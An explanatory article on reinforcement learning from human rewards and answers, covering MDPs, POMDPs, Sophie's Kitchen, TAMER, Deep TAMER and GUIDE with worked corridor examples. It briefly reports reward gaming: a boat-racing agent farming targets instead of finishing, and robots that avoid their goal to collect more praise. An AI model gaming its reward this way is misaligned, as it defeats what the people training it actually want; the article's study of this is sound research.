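# Human rewards and answers as feedback in reinforcement learning for goal-oriented tasks

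## Goal-oriented tasks and the two ways a teacher can give feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a numerical signal, usually computed with a formula written by an engineer. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person takes part while the program learns. She may watch a robot work and press one key for approval and another for disapproval, or she may answer a question from the robot, such as which room it is in or which tool she wants. Papers call this person a trainer, user, supervisor or oracle, and the word "teacher" covers all of them. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lists Cobot among the first examples. Cobot was a software agent in a text-based online community, whose many users jointly created the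 agent's reward function.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the robot is in some state s, which for a mobile robot may be just its position, and takes an action a. It then lands in a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), where T is the transition function, and receives a reward R(s, a), which is a single number. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the model is complete:

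MDP = (S, A, T, R, γ)

S and A are the sets of states and actions. "Markov" means that the state must contain enough information that, given the current state and action, knowing the earlier history does not improve predictions of the next state and reward.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The robot's algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the return being the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

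G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A myopic robot (γ = 0) considers only the immediate reward, while a robot with γ = 1 values a reward equally however late it arrives. One can also interpret γ as the probability that the run continues after each step, since the discounted sum equals the total reward the robot would expect if the run ended at each step with probability 1 − γ. According to Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, engineers who program the reward themselves rarely choose a γ below 0.9.

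### A corridor with a goal

A goal-oriented task has an end state that the robot must reach, such as a charging dock or a doorway. The conventional reward for such a task is −1 for every step and 0 for the step that arrives, so that the shortest route has the highest return. Small changes to these values can matter. If the reward is instead +1 on arrival and 0 for every other step, with γ = 1, then every route that eventually arrives has a return of 1, and the robot is not rewarded more for taking a shorter one.

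For example, a robot might be in a corridor of three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with the goal just beyond cell 2. It has two actions, forward and back. Both always work, except that a wall blocks the way back from cell 0, so the robot stays where it is if it tries to move back there.

| Cell | Forward leads to | Back leads to | Return of the direct route, γ = 1 | Return of the direct route, γ = 0.9 |
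|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

From cell 1, a robot that steps back once and then walks to the goal has an undiscounted return of −3, instead of −1 for walking straight there. If it paces between cells 0 and 1 forever, its return at γ = 0.9 is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Maximising the return therefore sends the robot to the goal if γ is above 0. A myopic robot gets almost no guidance from this reward, because both actions earn −1 in cells 0 and 1, and forward looks better than back only in cell 2.

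So far the run stops at the goal, which makes the task episodic. The robot then begins a new episode from a starting state, and nothing it earns there counts toward the return of its earlier steps. A continuing task never stops, so all later rewards count toward the return, subject to discounting. The same physical task can take either form. Knox and Stone built continuing versions of their test tasks by sending the robot back to the start whenever it would have reached the goal. They remark that this can be seen as tricking the robot into treating an episodic task as a continuing one.

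In the continuing corridor, moving forward from cell 2 leads to cell 0. The direct route then repeatedly earns −1, −1, 0, so its return from cell 0 is −1.9/(1 − 0.9³), or about −7.0. Pacing still yields −10. The best policy is therefore the same in both versions, but this is due to the −1 coding, and the best policies can differ under other rewards.

### When the robot cannot tell where it is

An MDP takes for granted that the robot can read off its own state. In an office building it often cannot, because two junctions look alike or a wheel has slipped. The partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as an MDP with a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The robot acts on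 a belief b, a probability distribution over states, and revises it after every step by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each possible new state after the move, based on the old belief. The factor O then weights each probability by how well that state fits the observation, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1.

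Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the formula with a four-cell corridor whose goal is the third cell. The robot recognises the goal when it gets there, but the other three cells look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west. If a wall at either end blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. At the start, the robot gives cells 1, 2 and 4 a probability of 0.333 each. It then moves east and does not see the goal.

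The move alone would give probabilities of 0.067 for cell 1, 0.300 for cell 2, 0.333 for the goal in cell 3 and 0.300 for cell 4. The robot does not observe the goal, which rules out cell 3, and dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.667 gives a new belief of 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without observing the goal, the belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now probably at the far end, in cell 4, although it has only observed that it is not at the goal.

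Once the robot has the belief, also remembering its past actions and observations does not help it choose better actions, so a POMDP policy needs only the belief as input. The hidden part of the state can be something other than a location, such as which of two objects the teacher wants, and the same formula applies.

This model needs no additions to represent asking. Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both. Asking for directions is therefore another action in A. The penalty for asking, such as a delay in reaching the goal, is included in R, and the reliability of the reply is included in O. Asking is worthwhile only when the better decisions that follow from the answer add more reward than asking takes away.

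### What a programmed reward leaves out

The three-cell corridor needs no teacher, because a line of code can detect when the agent arrives and give the reward. But a household robot must put things where its new owners want them and avoid habits they dislike, and the engineer at the factory cannot know these preferences. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. They add that a true reward function may not exist where the standard is a matter of taste.

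Hand-written substitute rewards can also go wrong. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite a program that steered a boat in a race and learned to hit special targets along the track because they brought more reward than moving toward the finish.

Even a correct goal reward can be too rare to learn from. Until the robot first reaches the goal, every step earns the same −1, so the rewards don't show which direction is better. A robot that chooses forward or back at random needs 12 moves on average to get from cell 0 to the goal. If the corridor had 30 cells, it would need 930, and a real building has many more wrong turns than a corridor. A teacher can approve the first step in the right direction long before the robot has reached the goal.

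With a teacher, however, the robot's algorithm no longer maximises a quantity that an engineer designed for the task. Knox and Stone distinguish the task objective, which is what the teacher wants done, from the learning objective, which is what the algorithm maximises. In their example, a woman teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding every action that brings it closer and no others. Her task objective is for the robot to reach her, but the learning objective might instead be the highest expected sum of all the rewards she will ever give.

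A robot can do very well on one objective and badly on the other, so Knox and Stone call a policy "MDP optimal" if it maximises the return and "task optimal" if it does best by the teacher's own standard. They found cases in which maximising human reward keeps a robot away from its goal. The robot's designer can change the learning objective, for example by choosing γ or by making the task continuing, and this also changes the teacher's job. With a high γ, she can in principle use rewards to communicate only the goal, and the robot can work out a new route when something blocks the old one. At γ = 0, she has to micromanage the robot, because her rewards must teach it the right action in every state.

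Training language models from human preferences has the same basic structure, because it also fits a reward model to people's judgements and then optimises behaviour against that model. The standard feedback for language models is a choice between two finished outputs, whereas a robot's teacher often reacts to single steps towards a goal or answers questions.

### Rewards the teacher sends, answers the robot requests

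The teacher can give feedback in two ways. She can send human reward, a positive or negative number, whenever she likes and about whatever she has in mind. She can also answer the robot's questions, in which case the robot chooses when to ask and what to ask about.

The two kinds of feedback have different weaknesses. Human reward always arrives a little after the behaviour that prompted it and may refer to one action or a whole series of them, so the robot's algorithm has to infer what the teacher meant. An answer is less ambiguous because it responds to a specific question. But asking interrupts the teacher, and the robot can only ask about uncertainties that its designer foresaw.

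Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared volunteered and requested feedback. In a virtual workshop, 44 people sorted crates while a robot moved around them, carrying crates to a conveyor belt. The participants judged with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group opened the rating window whenever they wished, while for the other group it appeared after every third crate the robot delivered.

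People who were prompted for ratings gave 9.2 each on average, compared with 5.2 for those who volunteered them, and did not report a clearly higher mental load. Of the prompted ratings, 93 per cent were positive, compared with 78 per cent of the volunteered ones. In a questionnaire afterwards, people said how safe they had felt, and the volunteered ratings matched these answers much better than the prompted ratings did.

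This result does not show that questions are a worse way to collect feedback. Coroiu and colleagues point out that the prompt appeared just as the robot had completed a delivery, which may have made people more generous. An automatic stop also prevented every collision, so the distance was always "sufficient" in a literal sense. Both groups pressed the same two buttons, so the experiment mainly concerns who should choose when feedback is given. It provides little evidence about questions such as "which object do you want?", which people cannot answer with either button.

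### Three places where a signal can enter the model

Suppose the robot in the three-cell corridor moves forward from cell 1 and the teacher presses the key for approval, giving a +1. The algorithm could use this +1 in three places in the formal model.

**The reward function.** The algorithm can treat the press as reward. Often it adds the human signal F to a programmed reward R, so that the robot maximises the return of R′ = R + F. *CueLearner* (2025) describes a large family of such methods and notes that a programmed reward reduces the human data they need. Other methods have no programmed reward. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) describes the task as an MDP in which the teacher's evaluation replaces R. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports the same set-up in many methods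 for robot control, where the algorithm learns a reward model, which predicts the teacher's reward for each state and action.

**The choice of action.** The press can instead count as evidence that forward was the right move in cell 1. The algorithm then makes forward more likely in that cell without changing the reward function. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list four parts of an algorithm that people can influence, and three of them concern the choice of action: the policy itself, the exploration of untried actions, and the value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. With methods that work on the policy or on exploration, the teacher doesn't have to express conflicting aims as numbers, but they rely on her knowing a nearly optimal way to do the task.

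Lastly, the robot can treat the press as an observation in a POMDP and use it to update its belief about the teacher's goal. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two goals, one beyond cell 2 and the other back in cell 0. If the teacher approves 80 per cent of moves toward her goal and 20 per cent of moves away from it, the press raises the probability of the goal beyond cell 2 to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The robot then plans a route to the more likely goal in the usual way.

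If the press is a reward and γ is above 0, a robot that has moved on to cell 2 may have a reason to go back and earn it again. If the press is evidence about the action or the goal, the robot earns no reward by repeating the move to get another press.

Answers can also enter at all three places. "You are in cell 1" changes the robot's belief about the state, and "go forward" informs its choice of action. A teacher who replies with a score for the last move supplies a value of the reward function, even though the robot had to ask for it.

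## How people use a reward button

What people mean when they press the reward key partly determines whether the key press belongs in the reward function, the choice of action or the belief. Isbell and colleagues' work on Cobot, an online agent rewarded by its users, led later researchers to expect that teachers get used to the activity and send less feedback over time.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal checked this expectation with 18 people, who each taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. They also questioned the more basic assumption that people use a reward signal the way the algorithm needs.

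### Sophie's Kitchen

The robot, Sophie, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. The flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and tray all start on the shelf. Sophie must combine the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, give a reward of −1 and send Sophie back to the start.

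*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) lists one successful sequence of 28 actions. The game gives −0.04 for every step short of the goal. With a discount factor of 0.75, a reward of 1 for the 28th action is worth only 0.75²⁷, or about 0.0004, at the first action. The programmed reward gives almost no guidance early in the task, so the teacher has to provide it.

Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. This number estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the algorithm updates the estimate:

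Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 · (r + 0.75 · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, and r includes any human reward. Each update moves the estimate 30 per cent of the way towards its new target. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the teacher sends +1 just after Sophie picks up the bowl. Leaving aside the step penalty, the estimate for picking up the bowl rises to 0.3. If this happens again while the estimates for the next state are still 0, the estimate rises to 0.51. Sophie then chooses the action with the highest estimate, or picks at random among them if several are nearly equal.

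The teacher sends a reward of any value between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up for positive or down for negative. She can do this at any time, and Sophie does not wait for her. She can also click on an object to show that her message is about it. The algorithm ignores the click and treats every message as an ordinary reward. Thomaz and colleagues included the clicks only to learn what people were trying to communicate.

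Participants were told that they could send feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. They could train for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could then do alone. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average. All but one succeeded. A software fault interrupted four sessions, so some of the analyses cover only 13 people. According to *Sophie’s Kitchen*, a short account of the project from the MIT Media Lab, the time participants needed depended greatly on their teaching strategy.

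### Rewards for the next action

If people used object rewards as feedback, they would click on the object Sophie had just used. Eight of the 18 participants did so for less than half of their object rewards. In interviews, many said they had been pointing to an object they wanted Sophie to use next or to avoid.

Thomaz and colleagues also looked for a case in which a reward could not be feedback on something the robot had done. When the robot, Sophie, faces the shelf and the empty bowl or tray is still on it, Sophie has done nothing useful with either object, so a positive reward for one of them can only mean "use this". Fifteen participants gave such rewards.

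Q-learning credits a reward to the action just taken, even when the teacher meant it to suggest the next one. Suppose Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, and the teacher clicks on the bowl and sends +1 to suggest picking it up. The algorithm raises its estimate for putting down the spoon from 0 to 0.3 and leaves its estimate for picking up the bowl at 0. This makes Sophie more likely to put the spoon down in future, which the teacher may not have wanted.

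The object clicks make this evidence unusually clear, but they may also have encouraged the behaviour by giving people a way to point. Some participants said they did not understand what an object reward meant to Sophie. The experiment does not show how many of the rewards with no object attached also referred to the next action.

### Teaching that changes during the session

Participants sent 0.77 rewards per action on average. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of training, although the work on Cobot had suggested that feedback would decline. By the third quarter, many participants were sending about one reward per action or more.

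Thomaz and colleagues think people sent more rewards because they realised that their feedback was working. Many participants described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. This describes Q-learning fairly well, because a new estimate affects behaviour only when the robot returns to the same state, often after a failure has sent it back to the start. The interviews support the idea that people noticed their feedback working, but they are weaker evidence than the logs. Sophie also did more things worth praising as it improved, which could have raised the ratio without any change in the teacher's understanding.

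The object rewards provide better evidence that people were learning about the algorithm. Many participants tried them early and then gave up, saying they did not seem to work. They were right, because an object reward had the same effect as any other reward.

### Rewards as encouragement

About 70 per cent of the rewards were positive, and most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still acting largely at random. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to motivate the robot, as they might a child or a pupil. They also suggest that, because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to a negative reward, people may have felt that it was ignoring them and stopped sending punishments.

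A later version of the game gave people a separate way to reward Sophie itself. MacQuarrie (2012), in a summary of a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that this evened out the positive and negative rewards. This fits the first explanation, since people who can send encouragement separately no longer need to mix it with their judgement of the last action. The summary does not give the size of the change.

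People's generosity also seems to depend on the circumstances. In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual workshop, people gave more generous ratings when prompted. A designer therefore cannot measure generosity once and subtract the same amount from every reward.

### Guidance, gaze and undo

Thomaz made three changes to the game in response to these findings. The first was a separate channel for guidance. Sophie pauses for 1.5 seconds before each action so the teacher can right-click on an object. If the teacher does, Sophie chooses at random among the actions that involve that object. Otherwise, Sophie chooses by its estimates as before. The left button still sends rewards, which update the estimates. A suggestion about the next action therefore no longer changes the estimate for the last one.

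Thomaz first tested the guidance channel herself on a simplified task, training ten robots with it and ten without. Sophie needed 39 per cent fewer actions to learn the task with guidance. Thomaz then compared ordinary teachers who could send both guidance and feedback with those who could send only feedback. Guidance reduced the number of actions by 55 per cent. With guidance, Sophie also spent 72 per cent of its time in states on or near an efficient route to the goal, compared with 60 per cent without it.

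In the second change, Sophie looks at the objects it might use before it acts. It looks for a second at the object of each action whose estimate is close to the highest. A long series of glances shows the teacher that the estimates do not yet favour one action, so this is a good time to help. People who played this version online gave more of their guidance when Sophie had several equally good options.

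The third change was an undo response to punishment. If the teacher sends a reward below −0.25, the algorithm lowers the estimate as usual, but Sophie also reverses its last action if it can. It puts down what it has just picked up or turns back the other way, but it cannot take the eggs back out of the bowl, because using an object is irreversible. Thomaz reasoned that a punishment can mean both that the last action was bad and that the next one should correct it. The undo response also shows the teacher at once that the punishment had an effect. Thomaz tested it online with 97 people.

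| Change | Measure | Average without the change | Average with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 |
| Guidance | Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Guidance | Different states visited | 124 | 63 |
| Gaze | Share of guidance given when Sophie had three or more equal options | 36% | 48% |
| Gaze | Share of guidance given when Sophie had three or fewer | 85% | 79% |
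| Undo | Actions needed to learn the task | 256 | 224 |
| Undo | Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Undo | Different states visited | 48 | 42 |

The two gaze measures overlap because cases with exactly three options count in both. The guidance and undo results are not directly comparable, since the online game offered at most five actions at a time, compared with seven in the original. Within each experiment, guidance roughly halved the training needed. Undo clearly reduced failures, but its effect on the total number of actions could be due to chance (p = 0.095). The gaze result is about when people gave guidance and does not show that Sophie learned faster.

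### Reward compared with control

These results suggest that ordinary people can teach by reward if they can also guide the robot. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) found this much harder with a different group of teachers. They rebuilt the kitchen and recruited 40 students and local residents, who rated their familiarity with machine learning at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

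Each participant taught the robot in three sessions by reward and three by control. Half started with reward and half with control. The reward version included guidance, gaze and undo. In the control version, the robot looked at the object or location it was about to use and then waited two seconds. The teacher could let the action go ahead or click on something else to choose a different action. The teacher sent no rewards in this version, and the algorithm gave a reward of 0.25 for an action the teacher allowed and 0.5 for one the teacher chose.

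After each session, the robot tried to bake the cake with no help. Only five of the 40 participants ever taught it the whole task by reward. With control, the robot did significantly better, and by their last session more than half of the participants taught it the whole task without any failures during training. The median first session lasted 9 minutes for participants who began with control and 16 minutes for those who began with reward. Participants also reported a lower workload with control, and 38 preferred it, often because they could tell the robot what to do. Ten still found the reward version more natural, some because the robot seemed to learn from its mistakes as a person would.

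Senft and colleagues mainly blame inconsistent rewards, since participants often failed to reward correct actions. They also note that the people in the original study knew more about machine learning. One of the researchers, following an optimal strategy, succeeded with both methods every time, so the robot could be taught with rewards. With reward, however, the researcher needed 4.5 minutes, compared with 0.6 with control, and could not prevent the robot from failing about three times per session.

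The learning rule probably also contributed to the low success rate. Senft and colleagues altered Q-learning so that the value of later states did not affect the estimates for earlier ones. In ordinary Q-learning, a reward for putting the tray in the oven gradually raises the estimates for the steps that lead there. In their version it does not, so the teacher has to teach each step separately. They chose this rule to ensure that all learning came from the teacher, and they expected ordinary Q-learning to perform better. The 12.5 per cent is therefore not a general estimate of how many people can teach by reward.

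The comparison also does not separate the benefit of choosing the actions from the benefit of consistent rewards. Control lets the teacher choose any action, including moves between locations, which the guidance clicks did not cover. It also rewards every permitted action automatically, so she cannot forget to reward one.

### The assumptions that people break

The reward function of an MDP is fixed, and it evaluates something that has already happened. A reward meant for the robot's next action does not fit this definition, because the robot has not yet chosen that action. Reinforcement learning has long had methods for delayed rewards, but they assign credit only to earlier actions.

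Changes in how people teach violate the assumption of a fixed reward function. If a teacher rewards a correct action half the time at first and every time later on, the action's average reward doubles although the task is the same. Sophie's algorithm can partly follow such changes because each update moves an estimate 30 per cent of the way to the new target. After ten updates, the estimate's earlier value carries less than 3 per cent of the weight (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). For the same reason, the estimates never settle while the teacher keeps changing. The reward also depends on what the teacher has come to believe about the robot, which cannot be inferred from the positions of the bowl and the eggs, so the state lacks information that the Markov assumption requires.

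When a teacher uses rewards as encouragement, the size of a reward no longer reflects the quality of the action. If Sophie makes a mistake and the teacher sends +0.5 to cheer it on, the algorithm raises the estimate for the mistake by up to 0.15. In the formula, a punishment can only lower an estimate, but people may also expect the robot to correct itself straight away.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives no special meaning to a teacher's silence. In Senft and colleagues' reward version, a correct step that the teacher forgot to praise received the usual penalty of −0.04, the same as a pointless step. In the control version, the teacher's silence counted as approval and earned the robot a reward of 0.25.

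## Learning to predict the teacher's reward

Sophie's algorithm put each reward straight into its estimate for the last action. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, instead uses the teacher's key presses to fit a reward model, R̂(s, a), that predicts her reward for any state and action. The robot takes the action with the highest prediction. Because the model can generalise, a teacher who has praised a move in one place may not have to praise it again in a similar place.

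### From a key press to an action

TAMER handles the delay between an action and the teacher's reward by using a probability distribution over her reaction time. Knox and Stone had people teach a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 cells, with one move about every 0.8 seconds. They assumed the delay was equally likely to be any value from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds.

The credit for a step is the probability that the press refers to it. Li and colleagues write this as an integral of the delay's probability density f:

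credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from (press time − end of step) to (press time − start of step)

With a uniform delay, a step's credit is the share of the 0.25-second window that falls within that step. Suppose the robot in the three-cell corridor runs on the same clock. It moves forward from cell 0, then forward from cell 1, and the teacher presses the approval key 0.3 seconds into the second move. She is reacting to behaviour between 0.4 and 0.15 seconds before the press, so the window opens 0.1 seconds before the second move begins and closes 0.15 seconds after it begins. The first move therefore gets 0.1/0.25, or 40 per cent, of the credit, and the second gets 60 per cent. A press in the first 0.15 seconds of a move counts entirely towards the previous move, and a press after 0.4 seconds counts entirely towards the current one.

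Each step's label starts at 0, and the algorithm adds the value of each press multiplied by the step's share of the credit. The +1 in the example makes the labels 0.4 and 0.6. If the teacher presses again 0.5 seconds into the second move, that move's label rises to 1.6. Two quick presses are therefore stronger praise than one, as Knox and Stone told their participants.

Once a step is too old to receive more credit, the model learns from its label. In Li and colleagues' notation, Φ(s, a) is a list of numbers that describe the state and action, w is a list of weights, and the prediction R̂(s, a) is the weighted sum w · Φ(s, a). The update moves the weights in proportion to the error:

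w ← w + α · (label − R̂(s, a)) · Φ(s, a)

Knox and Stone used a step size α of 0.2. In the simplest model, with a separate weight for each cell and action, labels of 0.4 and 0.6 raise the two predictions from 0 to 0.08 and 0.12. The next time the robot is in cell 1, it goes forward because the prediction for forward is 0.12 and the prediction for back is 0. In the model used in the grid-world study, praise in one cell also slightly raised the predictions for neighbouring cells.

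### What a discount factor of 0 buys and costs

A robot that planned ahead with the same reward model would rank actions by their long-term value:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′. TAMER sets γ to 0, which removes everything after the plus sign and leaves Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a). The reward model is then also the value function, and the robot does not need a model of which states its actions lead to. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as "reward replacement" because predicted human reward replaces the task's own reward. At γ = 0, though, the predicted reward also serves as a judgement of the action.

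This turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples. TAMER's target contains only the teacher's presses, whereas the target of each Q-learning update includes the robot's own estimate of the next state's value, which may still be wrong. Knox and Stone add that supervised learning gives designers a larger body of research to draw on, for instance on how to choose a model.

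If a teacher's reward already accounts for an action's future consequences, the robot need not consider later rewards itself. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compare a teacher's feedback with the usual programmed reward for chess, which is 0 until the game ends. Someone watching the game can object to a bad move immediately, because she has already thought about its consequences. They also accept that her judgement is imperfect, since people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

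In the mountain car task, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. Cars that 19 people taught with TAMER did far better in the early episodes than cars that learned from the programmed reward, but many of the latter overtook them with more practice. In another experiment, 27 people taught TAMER to play Tetris, and eight of the resulting players could not clear ten lines in a game.

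But the teacher then has to micromanage the robot. Suppose she presses the key only when the corridor robot reaches its goal. She teaches it to go forward from cell 2, but the predictions for cells 0 and 1 stay near 0, so the robot doesn't learn to go to cell 2. She has to praise the forward move in each cell, except where the model generalises from other cells. A higher γ would spare her this, but it can also lead a robot to avoid its goal to get more praise.

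### Combining the model with a programmed reward

When an engineer can write a correct reward, the teacher can speed up early learning and the programmed reward can drive later improvement. Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways to combine the two in the mountain car task. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) retested the four that had worked best and added a second task, in which a cart must keep a pole upright. In both articles, someone trained the reward model first, and SARSA(λ), a standard learning algorithm related to Q-learning, then used it.

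To succeed fully, a combination had to beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the reward model alone on total reward over the run and on final performance.

| Method | Rule | Mountain car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′ = R + βR̂ | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, and the model alone at the end | No significant change from SARSA(λ) |
| Q augmentation | Q′ = Q + βR̂, for choosing actions and for updates | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, and the model alone at the end | Full success, but well behind the two methods below |
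| Action biasing | Q′ = Q + βR̂, only for choosing actions | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Take the model's preferred action with probability β, otherwise choose as usual | Full success | Full success |

β sets the strength of the teacher's influence. For every method except Q augmentation, β shrinks after each episode so the teacher's mistakes do not limit the robot permanently. Knox and Stone (2010) multiplied β by 0.98 after each episode, which leaves 13 per cent of the original influence after 100 episodes.

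The corridor example shows why it matters whether the teacher influences the choice of action or the update. The programmed reward is −1 per step, except that the step that reaches the goal earns 0. Suppose that early in training the robot's estimates in cell 1 are still wrong, at −3.0 for forward and −2.5 for back, and the reward model predicts 0.8 for forward and −0.4 for back. With β = 1, action biasing adds these predictions to the estimates, giving −2.2 for forward and −2.9 for back, so the robot moves forward. The update then uses only the programmed reward, so with practice the estimate for forward can reach its true value of −1, the sum of −1 for the move to cell 2 and 0 for the move to the goal. Reward shaping would instead train the estimate on a reward of −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, which mixes the distance to the goal with the teacher's approval.

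Knox and Stone found that methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they affected the updates. The ranking was the same when Knox and Stone varied β. Still, the evidence comes from two small simulated tasks and three reward models, one of them trained by a researcher.

In their 2012 article, the teacher can also step in while the robot is already learning from the programmed reward. The algorithm raises the model's influence around the states and actions that the teacher has recently judged, and slowly lowers it when she stops giving feedback. If β only shrank over time, late feedback would have almost no effect.

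### Deep TAMER

In the early TAMER tasks, a short list of numbers could describe each state. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple regression model with a deep neural network so that people could teach an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. Each state consisted of the last two images, or 51,200 numbers.

A few minutes of key presses cannot train a large network from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues trained the first part of theirs in advance, without a teacher. They recorded images from random play and trained this part to compress each state into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the images. During teaching, only the small final part changed. It had two layers of 16 units and an output for each of the four possible actions.

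They also used each press more than once. The algorithm stored every press with the actions it might refer to, and made an extra update from this store every 10 time steps, while the teacher pressed a key about once every 25 time steps. A 15-minute session produced around 1,000 presses.

Deep TAMER uses credit differently too. For a press of value h and an action with credit c, the network minimises

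c · (R̂(s, a) − h)²

For the +1 in the corridor, this rule would pull both predictions towards +1, the second move's more strongly. The grid-world version pulls them towards 0.4 and 0.6. Warnell and colleagues thought the new rule came closer to what people mean, which is to judge individual actions. They allowed for delays of up to 4 seconds, which worked better than a distribution that favoured short delays, probably because teachers waited to see how many pins fell.

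Nine people each played two games, practised teaching for 10 minutes and then taught a new agent for 15. On average, the agents passed their teachers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents became better players than their teachers. Another nine people used the original TAMER with a linear model, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time also learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes.

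Bowling suits this method well. Only a few decisions affect each ball, and the result is visible within seconds, so a myopic agent is at little disadvantage. Two games also give little evidence of how well a person plays.

### GUIDE and continuous scores

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) changed both the signal and its place in the model. The teacher holds the mouse over a window instead of pressing keys, and the mouse's position gives a score between −1 and 1 for every decision the agent makes. This simplifies the credit problem, because the algorithm can shift all scores back by a fixed delay. After trying the system themselves, the researchers chose a delay of 2 seconds for a bowling game and 1 second for two maze games.

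GUIDE then adds the score to the programmed reward and runs DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. With this discount factor, GUIDE takes future human reward into account, unlike TAMER. In one maze game, Find Treasure, the programmed reward is +10 for reaching the treasure and −1 per step, and the agent sees only the areas it has explored. In the other maze game, the agent has to catch an opponent that runs away.

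In GUIDE, fifty people with no training in the method each taught an agent for 10 minutes per game while a second network learned to imitate their scores. The network then replaced them for another 10 minutes. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of DDPG alone, and it reached DDPG's level in half the time. In bowling, all methods performed about equally. In Find Treasure, agents also explored the maze more efficiently after two minutes of feedback, although agents without a teacher eventually caught up.

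GUIDE also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER in the mazes by up to 40 percentage points. However, Deep TAMER received discrete feedback, used γ = 0 and had no programmed reward, and any of these differences could explain the gap. The comparison with plain DDPG is easier to interpret because both agents had the programmed reward and only GUIDE had a teacher.

GUIDE succeeded with reward shaping, the method that came last in Knox and Stone's tests. This does not overturn their ranking, because Zhang and colleagues did not try action biasing or control sharing. Reward shaping could also help more in GUIDE's tasks, where the programmed reward rarely showed whether the agent was getting closer to its goal, while the teacher gave a score at every step. Each run of Find Treasure ended after 15 seconds, which limited how much praise an agent could collect without finding the treasure.

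### Silence and fatigue

The effect of a teacher's silence depends on how the algorithm treats steps without feedback. In the grid-world study, the model learned from every step, and a step without a press had a label of 0. If earlier praise has raised a prediction to 0.5, three visits without a press lower it to 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 0.26. So if a teacher stops pressing because she is satisfied, the model gradually unlearns her earlier praise.

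Knox and Stone updated their reward models for the mountain car only when the teacher had sent reward, and Deep TAMER also skips steps that no press could refer to. The prediction then stays at 0.5, but the algorithm cannot distinguish a teacher who agrees from one who has stopped watching. GUIDE's mouse window avoids gaps in the feedback, but if the teacher looks away with the mouse still in the window, the agent presumably keeps receiving her last score.

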